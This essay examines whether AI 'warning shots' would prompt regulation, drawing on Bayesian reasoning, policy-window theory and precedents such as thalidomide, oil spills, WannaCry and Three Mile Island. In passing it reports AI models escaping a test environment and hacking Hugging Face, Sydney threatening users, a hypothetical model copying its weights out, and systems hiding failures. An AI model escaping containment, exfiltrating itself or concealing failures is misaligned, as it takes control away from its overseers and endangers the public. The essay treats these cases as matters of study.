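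Even if everybody agreed that AI was to blame, they might draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that leaves survivors to come from an AI system far weaker than a superintelligence, which would be much more capable than people. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could say the real danger was bad users and that they had to hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could say a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the incident was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

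A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might also make governments want more of it. TekhneMakre, another commenter on lc's post, thought AI looked like "the next big superweapon". Countries regulate nuclear power stations strictly, but they also built thousands of nuclear weapons once they understood what these could do. Jackson Wagner worried that regulators would shut down the most advanced projects and that others would later take over, perhaps abroad or in secret. Dangerous AI would then arrive later, but it would be less likely to have been made safe. He thought the response would have to be at least as fierce as current efforts against nuclear proliferation to do more good than harm.

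Rob Bensinger found lc's title overconfident and thought a disaster could either delay or hasten advanced AI. He expected that a disaster would turn failure into success only if civilisation was already very close to succeeding, and lc agreed with this last point. The two disagree less than the title suggests, because lc is confident that a disaster with an obvious culprit would bring heavy restrictions, but not that those restrictions would solve the problem.

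### Who would recognise a warning

A warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", according to *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern. A near miss can therefore look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. People who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to believe in the risk once something convinces them, and they rarely specify what would.

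Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. It could not carry out the threats, and people made jokes and songs about it. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and the behaviour soon seemed normal. Engineers who study accidents call this pattern the normalisation of deviance. When small failures have no consequences, people stop worrying about them, and investigators find the ignored warnings only after a disaster. The Cold War's nuclear near misses are similarly ambiguous. Some people think they show how lucky the world was, while others point out that no war followed.

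An event is therefore most likely to serve as a warning to people who have already heard of the danger, can recognise a sign of it while it is still news, and have some idea of what to do next. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the September 11 attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as their opportunity even though Iraq was largely unconnected to the attacks. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted to.

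A disaster can still matter even though it moves only people who were already persuaded that AI is risky, because many of them don't treat the risk as urgent. A shocking event can make it their top priority, and it also shows them that others are worried. The effect of a disaster probably depends on the persuasion that came before it, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

Different audiences would also react to different events. Many AI safety researchers would be alarmed if a company caught a model copying its own weights to an outside server, because they know how hard it would be to switch off hidden copies. A security official without that background might conclude that something odd had happened and the company had dealt with it. The official would be more likely to worry about new biological weapons, attacks on power grids or a sudden improvement in a rival's drones. But these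 events are also more likely to be taken as reasons to develop AI faster.

The Hugging Face breach also looked different from inside and outside OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether it would finally lead to regulation. An OpenAI employee, whose remarks to TIME appear in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity*, agreed that it felt like a big warning shot from outside the company, but said that related incidents had been happening inside for a while and that staff always tried to patch them. The people with the most evidence of such incidents may therefore have had the most time to get used to them. Among the wider public, political groups that get their news from different feeds may no longer hear the same warning at all, according to the forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological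 collapse*.

Some campaigners think politicians could be persuaded to regulate AI without a disaster. Politicians could usually wait for a plane crash or a chemical spill before they regulated, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, and if they understood this, they might treat it like the threat of war. Governments recognized the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone detonated one.

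That example also shows the limits of the argument. Governments responded to their early understanding of nuclear weapons by trying to build them first. Personal danger gives leaders a reason to act without waiting for a disaster, but a leader who believes that AI could be deadly might either support a treaty or decide that the only safe course is to build it before a rival does.

### How much an incident should change a belief

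Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much anyone should learn from an incident. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability that the AI systems now in development are dangerous. A serious incident in the coming year is 60% likely if they are dangerous and 20% likely if they are not, since harmless systems also malfunction. After an incident, the probability of danger is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

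After a year without an incident, the probability that the systems are dangerous is 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%. An incident is informative because it is three times as likely if the systems are dangerous as if they are safe. If it were equally likely either way, it would provide no evidence, however shocking it was.

This could happen if dangerous systems hid their early failures. In the table, the 10% starting point and the 20% chance of an incident with harmless systems stay fixed, while the chance that dangerous systems fail in public varies.

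| Behaviour of dangerous systems | Chance of an incident if systems are dangerous | Belief after an incident | Belief after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail openly | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Half fail openly, half hide | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| They look just like harmless ones | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| They hide so well that they seem safer | 10% | 5% | 11% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that no news is good news holds in the first two rows and fails in the others. In the last row, a quiet year is slightly bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", which would put the most capable systems in the bottom half of the table. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to put today's less capable systems nearer the top. Both could be right. In that case, a series of visible failures by weak systems would be evidence of danger, but a later period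 without failures should not reassure anyone.

The same arithmetic explains why people can rationally disagree about the same incident. Someone who thinks harmless systems would cause such incidents 60% of the time has no reason to change their mind when one occurs. Confusion about causes also weakens the evidence. If the public hears of only half of the real incidents, and has a 10% chance of wrongly blaming AI for something in a year without one, then a report of an incident raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 17%.

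Whether a change of belief should affect policy depends on how much is at stake. In the earlier two-period example, the threshold for waiting was a 5% probability of danger if the loss was permanent and 25% if it was recoverable. A government that starts with an estimate of 10% should already be waiting if the loss is permanent, and neither an incident nor a quiet year would change that. If the loss is recoverable, it should deploy, and an incident would raise its estimate to 25%, where deploying and waiting are equally good. For a more sceptical government that starts at 2%, an incident would raise the estimate to nearly 6%, just enough to justify waiting if the loss is permanent. On these numbers, an incident is most useful for persuading sceptics to guard against irreversible harm.

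### The argument that safety work makes failure worse

If people learn from small failures, preventing those failures might have a drawback. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2024) went further and argued that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. They present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

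They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip but could not prevent the fall. With the chalk, she will fall from higher up and may die, whereas a fall now would only break a few bones. It would be wrong to give her the chalk. The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
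2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not make them more dangerous over time.

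The argument depends heavily on its first premise, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a first failure would do 1 unit of damage in the first year, the potential damage grows by 20% a year, and safety work cuts the annual chance of failure from 50% to 25%. If the danger continues indefinitely, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.25 without safety work and 2.5 with it, as the argument predicts. But if people learn to make AI reliably safe after five years, the expected damage is 1.15 without safety work and 1.02 with it, because safety work gives them a better chance of getting through those five years without any failure.

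Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect this "optimists" and give three reasons to doubt them. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices. Random destruction requires none of the precision that near-perfect safety does. And even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to expect some risk at any given time, but they do not make failure certain. If the chance of failure were 10% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total chance would never reach 20%. The optimists' view does require the risk to shrink faster than the potential damage grows, and nobody knows whether it will.

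Another reply is to adopt measures that limit the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures rely on the same fallible people and may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb and grab them as she fell. Much real safety work is more like a handle than chalk. For example, Gruetzemacher's proposed robots, which stop working unless people renew their authorisation, would limit the harm from a powerful system as well as a weak one.

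A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure, since a more serious failure might teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, so safety work would make each fall worse. In a footnote, they consider the view that a serious first failure would end climbing for good, while a mild one would not. They find this view somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

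They also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be this certain of later AI disasters, and that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself.

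That reply exposes what seems to be the argument's weakest point. A fall ends a climb, but an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would not by itself make AI less powerful. If developers carried on as before, the world would suffer both the early failure and the later ones. In the calculation above, safety work doubles the expected damage from the first failure, however long that failure takes to occur. But if failures change nothing, safety work halves the expected damage from all failures over any given period. Withholding safety work therefore makes sense only if an early failure would serve as a warning that stops AI development or changes its course, and there are many reasons to doubt that it would.

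The climber story also leaves out the option of persuading her to climb down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible implications of their argument, so the argument can support slower development as well as less safety work.

*When is AI safety research harmful?*, a forum post, makes a related argument that does not depend on failure being certain. Its concern is that developers, like the companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, tolerate more risk than society should. Suppose a developer will release a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but society should accept a risk of at most 1%. Safety research that cuts the risk from 15% to 8% then leads to a release that would not have happened without it, and the world is worse off. If the developer would have released the system at 15% anyway, the same research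 nearly halves the risk. Safety research is therefore more reliably beneficial if someone other than the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

### The objection to hoping for a disaster

Some people who fear extinction have said they hope for a smaller catastrophe first. lc sympathised with those who hoped a botched AI system would kill "only" 10 million people and give humanity a second chance. Others find this callous, because the people who would die are among those AI safety work is meant to protect, and hoping for their deaths treats them as a means of passing a law. They also find it condescending to assume that the public cannot understand a danger until enough people have died from it.

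One possible defence of hoping for a smaller disaster is that hoping harms nobody and that 10 million deaths are better than extinction. This comparison assumes that the smaller disaster would prevent the larger one. If the response to it were weak or misdirected, the 10 million deaths would be in addition to any caused by a later disaster.

Someone who expects a failure to help their cause has less reason to prevent it and more reason to exaggerate an ambiguous one. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions a suspicion that researchers who believe the risks are very high have already overstated some signs of misbehaviour in AI models, consciously or not. Anyone who refused to do safety work because of the climber argument would go further, knowingly leaving others exposed to a failure they thought they could delay.

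People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as when they buy fire insurance. The post recommends deciding in advance how to respond to different kinds of incident, because panic and self-interest will distort the decision afterwards. Before a company has had an accident, it can say fairly impartially which accidents ought to make it stop.

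## How governments responded to past disasters in other fields

Governments have dealt with many recoverable disasters, and their responses are better evidence of how they might respond to an AI disaster than an imagined scenario is. They passed a major law within a year of some disasters but did little after others that caused far more harm. Political scientists attribute much of this difference to what was already under way when the disaster struck.

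### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known explanation comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how the US federal government chose which problems to work on. His 1984 book drew on a "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, people and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three such "streams" in government.

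In the problem stream, officials notice a problem and come to think that the government should deal with it. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, academics and lobbyists work out proposals, usually slowly and out of public view. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood affect whether politicians want to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

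Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain Kingdon's view that advocates prepare solutions before a government notices a problem, instead of the government designing one afterwards. Attention can shift to a problem and away again before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch. A proposal may also need years of revision before it is technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", sometimes with proposals first written for a different problem. Kingdon called the people who connect a solution to a problem policy entrepreneurs.

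Most policy windows close before anyone can use them. An event may put a problem on the agenda without changing the law because no proposal is ready, because those in power dislike the available proposal, or because other news displaces the event. On a crowded agenda, even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry that people already had. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may keep their attention on a problem only if they know a solution exists. If so, having a proposal ready saves time once the window opens and also helps keep it open.

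Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Agenda Setting in the Policy Process* defines a focusing event as one that does or could do harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to officials at almost the same time. The company or agency responsible therefore has little time to prepare its account. The lecture slides also distinguish several levels of agenda. Roughly, the systemic agenda is what people are discussing, the institutional agenda is what a government body has taken up, and the decision agenda is what it is about to decide. A disaster can easily put an issue on the systemic agenda without getting it onto the decision agenda.

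In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. These findings concern agendas, and the law can stay the same even when the agenda changes. In *After Disaster*, Birkland concluded that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results than a highly visible oil spill, partly because politicians were already so divided over nuclear power.

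In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, he later criticised his original models for concentrating on the attributes of events and ignoring the state of the policy and politics streams. The scale and shock of a disaster alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether a law will follow.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Companies were selling the sedative thalidomide in 46 countries by the late 1950s, and many doctors recommended it for morning sickness. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 babies with birth defects, such as shortened or missing limbs. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced in November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and many countries had banned it by March 1962.

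For the United States as a whole, thalidomide was closer to a near miss than to a catastrophe, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better safety data. The manufacturer had still given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in a loosely supervised trial. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

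Congress already had a bill on the drug industry, but for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly because he thought drug prices were too high and advertisements misled patients, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. He also wanted to limit drug companies' patent rights. In June 1962, the Kennedy administration and the industry proposed a version without patent provisions. Kefauver protested, and the bill seemed to have failed.

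A month later, Kefauver's subcommittee gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal. The scholar Daniel Carpenter, quoted in the magazine Asterisk, called this "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". The story alarmed the public, and Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, eleven months after Lenz's warning but only three months after the newspaper story.

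Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. The 1962 law made companies wait for the FDA's approval, show through controlled studies that the drug worked, and report serious side effects after it went on sale. It also required informed consent from patients in trials. The best-known change, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had blocked it under the existing safety rules. Congress also dropped most of the measures to increase price competition that Kefauver had originally wanted, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts. The disaster gave the law the votes it needed to pass, but much of its content came from earlier arguments about drug prices.

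More than sixty years later, American drug companies must still prove that their products work, but people disagree about whether the law was well designed. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after them, but these averages don't show how many of the missing drugs would have been valuable. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the amendments an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched testing on animals, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice.

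### Two oil spills

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Congress had been arguing for fourteen years about how to regulate the clean-up of oil spills, and Birkland found that public outrage over the visible damage ended the deadlock. Companies' legal liability had been far too low to cover such a spill, according to notes on his work published by MIT OpenCourseWare. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The Act, which is still in force, gave oil companies and the federal government more responsibility for cleaning up spills and phased out single-hulled tankers.

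In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and the damaged well released more than three million barrels of oil, roughly twelve times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Within six weeks, the Obama administration imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling, which it lifted that October. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected revenue from drilling and regulated its safety, and gave these jobs to separate agencies.

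Congress did much less after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2012 law sent most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf region but set no new standards for drilling. The Interior Department issued a major safety rule for wells in 2016, six years after the explosion, and loosened it in 2019 under a new administration.

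The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 was smaller than the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 but led to a bigger law, so the amount of oil cannot explain the difference. Preparation may explain it, because Congress had worked on spill clean-up legislation for years before 1989 and seems to have had no equally mature bill on well safety in 2010. A new law may also have seemed less necessary in 2010 because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 already made companies pay for clean-up, and BP, which operated the well, quickly promised $20 billion for claims. The Senate was also more polarised by then, and many people in the Gulf states depended on drilling for their jobs and opposed the moratorium on deepwater drilling. All of these explanations fit the facts, and two spills are not enough to choose between them.

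The executive branch acted much sooner than Congress after Deepwater Horizon. It could also reverse its decisions much more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. Which body acts therefore matters, as well as how soon, in judging the response to an AI disaster.

### Finance, ransomware and a pandemic

Many disasters cross borders, and no legislature can bind every country. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examined three such cases in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They argue that binding global rules on AI are not feasible at present because the United States and China are competing too hard, and that a crisis might change this, though they do not wish for one. They warn that past crises have often led to some kind of governance, but not reliably to good governance.

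Chatham House treats the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a success. By its figures, the crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values, and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and emergency powers to support banks immediately, so they could debate permanent rules later. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and international regulators agreed the Basel III standards on bank capital later that year.

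These reforms, in which poorer countries had little say, brought closer supervision and required banks to hold more capital. Regulators now score the largest banks on their importance to the world's financial system, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces stricter supervision and must hold extra capital. The Financial Stability Board still coordinates this work. The reforms have mostly lasted, although Congress freed many mid-sized American banks from the strictest supervision in 2018.

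WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including computers at over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service. It cost the health service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. The attackers, whom investigators later linked to North Korea, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already published a fix for. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet domain name.

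The UK had opened its National Cyber Security Centre only months before WannaCry, and the centre had the technical credibility to coordinate the response. The government then centralised its handling of cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. WannaCry did not lead to any single law, so the delay between the attack and legislation can't be measured. It also led to very little new international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction over such attacks or a procedure ready for them. Chatham House thinks it at least helped establish a norm against attacking hospitals. Criminals have not respected that norm, and in 2021 ransomware disabled the systems of Ireland's health service.

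Official figures put deaths from COVID-19 above seven million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce its advice. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China imposed strict restrictions, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. The World Health Assembly did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. Chatham House finds that the agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness is missing or non-binding, so there are few rules yet whose durability can be judged.

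It attributes the success after 2008 to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, institutions already existed, people understood the causes, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. During the pandemic, by contrast, people disputed where the virus came from, distrusted experts and blamed one another's governments.

Here Chatham House seems to disagree with lc, who expected a disaster to bring strict regulation if the public had someone to blame. Both could be right, lc about domestic law and Chatham House about treaties. A legislature has an obvious target when a company is at fault, but governments negotiating a treaty can each treat the disaster as somebody else's fault. An accident at an American AI company could make it easier for Congress to pass a law and harder for the United States and China to sign an agreement.

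### The problem with choosing cases

The table compares the six disasters. The times run from the first public warning or the event itself to the main rule.

| Disaster | Time to the main rule | What was ready | Did the response last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 11 months | A bill on prices and advertising | Yes |
| *Exxon Valdez* | 17 months | Fourteen years of work on a law | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | Under 6 weeks for the moratorium; 6 years for the safety rule | Executive powers, but no mature bill | Moratorium lifted; rule later loosened |
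| Financial crisis | 22 months from Lehman's collapse | Central banks and international forums | Mostly |
| WannaCry | No single rule | A new national cyber agency | National changes did; little international change |
| COVID-19 | Over 5 years | An organisation without enforcement powers | Too early to tell |

Preparation looks important in this table, but the six cases are a small sample and not a random one. Writers often start with laws and trace each one back to a disaster, which leaves out the disasters that led to no law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred disasters occur and that a bill is ready for forty of them. Congress passes a law after ten of those forty and after two of the other sixty. A historian who studies only the twelve laws will find that ten had a bill ready, and may conclude that a disaster and a ready bill usually produce a law, when they do so only a quarter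 of the time. The bill still makes a big difference, because the rate without one is about 3%, but the historian could not calculate either rate from the twelve laws alone. To measure how much the disasters added, the historian would also need to know how often similar bills pass in years without a disaster.

Chatham House avoids the worst form of this problem. It deliberately chose three cases that differ in global impact, in how closely countries' fortunes were linked and in the style of response, and one of them is a failure. But it draws four conditions from these cases. The financial crisis met all four, while the pandemic missed several at once, so comparing the two cannot show which conditions mattered. The pandemic also struck every major power, but that was not enough to make them cooperate.

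Kingdon's framework has a similar weakness. Analysts can easily say that a window was open once a law has passed, and they can always say that the streams never met if no law passes. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. They report complaints that such studies lack rigour and don't define or measure the framework's main concepts consistently. In response, researchers have begun to test shared hypotheses. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of things to check than for calculating how likely a law is to pass.

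Some rules would also have come without the disaster. The UK brought in security duties for essential services in 2018, a year after WannaCry, but it was carrying out a European directive from 2016. Thalidomide is stronger evidence that disasters lead to regulation, because Kefauver's drug bill had stalled just before the news broke and passed unanimously soon after.

Chatham House claims that lasting international governance has rarely come from foresight alone. Studying crises provides weak support for this claim, because it misses cases where foresight prevented a crisis. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States is one such case, though within a single country, and it became famous only because other countries had approved the drug. Some governments have also regulated AI without waiting for a catastrophe.

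Every disaster in the table was also recoverable, so they show very little about how well governments act on a forecast of an unrecoverable one.

### How an AI disaster would compare

Chatham House thinks lasting rules are most likely after a crisis that people can describe clearly, that hurts all the major powers equally, and that occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. An AI system that disrupted banks around the world might fit this description, because financial regulators already have powers and are used to working together. An AI-assisted pandemic would be more like COVID-19, but people could dispute its origin even more. Gradual disempowerment might not be a focusing event, because people would not all learn of it at once.

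If an AI agent running on its developer's own servers did great harm, the developer would be as easy to blame as Exxon was, provided investigators could show what the agent had done. But if somebody had used a modified copy of a publicly released model, the original developer could say it had no control over the copy. An AI incident might also be harder for the public to picture. Photographs of children with missing limbs and birds covered in oil needed no technical explanation, whereas a model that escaped and was caught before it did any damage would leave nothing to photograph.

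The earlier disasters also had remedies that people broadly understood. Engineers knew how to build a double hull, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that WannaCry exploited. After an AI disaster, developers might have no reliable way to stop a model from doing the same thing again. A proposal would then fail Kingdon's test of technical feasibility unless it kept such models off the market or out of development. Even that might not be enough if only one country did it, because the United States can stop a drug or a single-hulled tanker at its border more easily than an AI system that runs abroad.

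The biggest difference between AI and these earlier cases may be how quickly the technology changes. Congress took seventeen months to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and tankers changed little in that time. An AI developer could replace its most capable model several times in the same period, so a law written around the model that caused a disaster might take effect after companies had moved on to systems its drafters had never seen.

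## How past accidents changed what industries built

Companies can change course much faster than legislatures can. After an accident, they may abandon the technology or build less of it, and they may do more research into making it safer. Customers may switch to competitors inside or outside the industry.

Several of these effects can occur together, and it is hard to tell how much of each the accident caused. An industry that shrinks after a disaster may have been shrinking already. The most convincing studies therefore compare the affected technology with something similar that the accident did not affect.

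### Abandonment

Germany closed about half of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan and shut the last three in April 2023. The accident was not the only cause, because Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power more gradually.

Companies can also abandon a market because they fear lawsuits. After patients sued over failed implants, American polymer suppliers restricted sales to implant makers, which caused the drop in implant patenting that the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so leaving the market cost them much less than losing a lawsuit would have.

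### Three Mile Island

Orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, although the forum writer lc blamed the regulation that followed the accident for making new reactors uneconomic. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* gives 41 orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. Over the 1970s, the cost of building a reactor more than doubled, and the average construction time grew from about seven years to twelve.

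In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researcher Koomey and Nate Hultman found that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, which left utilities with far more generating capacity than they needed. Interest rates then reached about 20%, making it much more expensive to borrow to build a power station. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

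The accident still made things worse. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* counted 97 cancellations since 1972, half of them after the accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, but they think the other causes together did more to prevent new orders. They also say nobody will ever know exactly how much each cause contributed. Three Mile Island probably turned a slump into a standstill, so it is a much weaker precedent for AI than it is in lc's version. AI companies in 2026 have rapidly growing demand and plenty of investors, so an accident of similar size might slow them much less.

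Three Mile Island had a clearer effect on how utilities ran the reactors they already had. According to Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, a presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to guarantee safety, and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. The utilities had reached a similar view within weeks of the accident. Directors of their new inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that many in the industry had seen the need for it by April and May 1979.

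Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors operating data, visits plants and shares what each operator learns with the rest. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). After Chernobyl, operators in other countries set up a similar association, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

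Utilities had a financial reason to accept this intrusion. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they all contribute to the compensation if one plant has a serious accident. The commentator Jack Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring one another, and that a plant outside INPO would now find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007. This measure is useful because, as *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains, most unplanned outages begin with an emergency stop, which strains equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. INPO does not deserve all the credit for the decline, because the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period.

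Newer companies are less keen to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. Something similar could happen in AI, where no law makes developers pay for one another's accidents. If the largest developers founded an inspection club after a scare, it might not include the companies that most needed inspecting.

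### Chernobyl

The fire at Chernobyl in April 1986 released radioactive material for around nine days. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate how much nuclear construction the accident prevented. For the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, they compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the accident, controlling for constant differences between countries.

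The simplest estimate is that each country added, on average, 0.3 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl, or 389 fewer across 34 countries over 38 years. Adjusting for national income or for each country's own trend roughly doubles the estimated yearly drop. The drop was much larger in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 than in the other 19.

Every country knew about Chernobyl, so this design has no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The estimate therefore attributes to the accident anything else that slowed construction after 1986. Makarin and colleagues extrapolate a loss of 173 plants in the United States, but American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978 and would soon have run out of reactors to finish even without the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as just one factor in the slowdown.

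The paper has better evidence on how opponents of nuclear power used the accident. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were less likely to cast pro-nuclear votes, especially when the vote was close. There was no such pattern before the accident. In Britain, Members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear energy. A general concern for safety probably doesn't explain this change, because they did not talk more about hospitals, clean air or nuclear weapons, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change.

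Chernobyl therefore seems to have strengthened a campaign that coal, oil and gas interests were already running. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) also reports that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. As with other focusing events, what people wanted beforehand affected the outcome. Groups that already oppose AI, perhaps because it threatens their jobs or copyrights, could likewise use an AI accident to win restrictions that have little to do with safety.

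### CT scanners

A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines many X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation because staff had set up a CT scanner incorrectly. The *New York Times* then ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years, and doctors and patients became much more aware of the danger.

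Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used this scare to test whether an accident changes the direction of research. They compared eight categories of patent for controlling or protecting against radiation from diagnostic equipment with 132 categories covering the equipment's other features. Both groups belong to the same industry, so a recession or a general boom in medical imaging should have affected them alike.

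Patenting in the safety categories rose by about 110% after 2010, relative to the comparison group. Patenting in the other categories stayed roughly level, so companies did not obviously cut other research to pay for safety. Some might still have moved money from other research to safety, which would exaggerate the result, so Galasso and Luo tried more distant comparisons, such as ultrasound machines and artificial joints. With these, the estimated increase was 56% to 87% in most versions and 36% in the strictest one.

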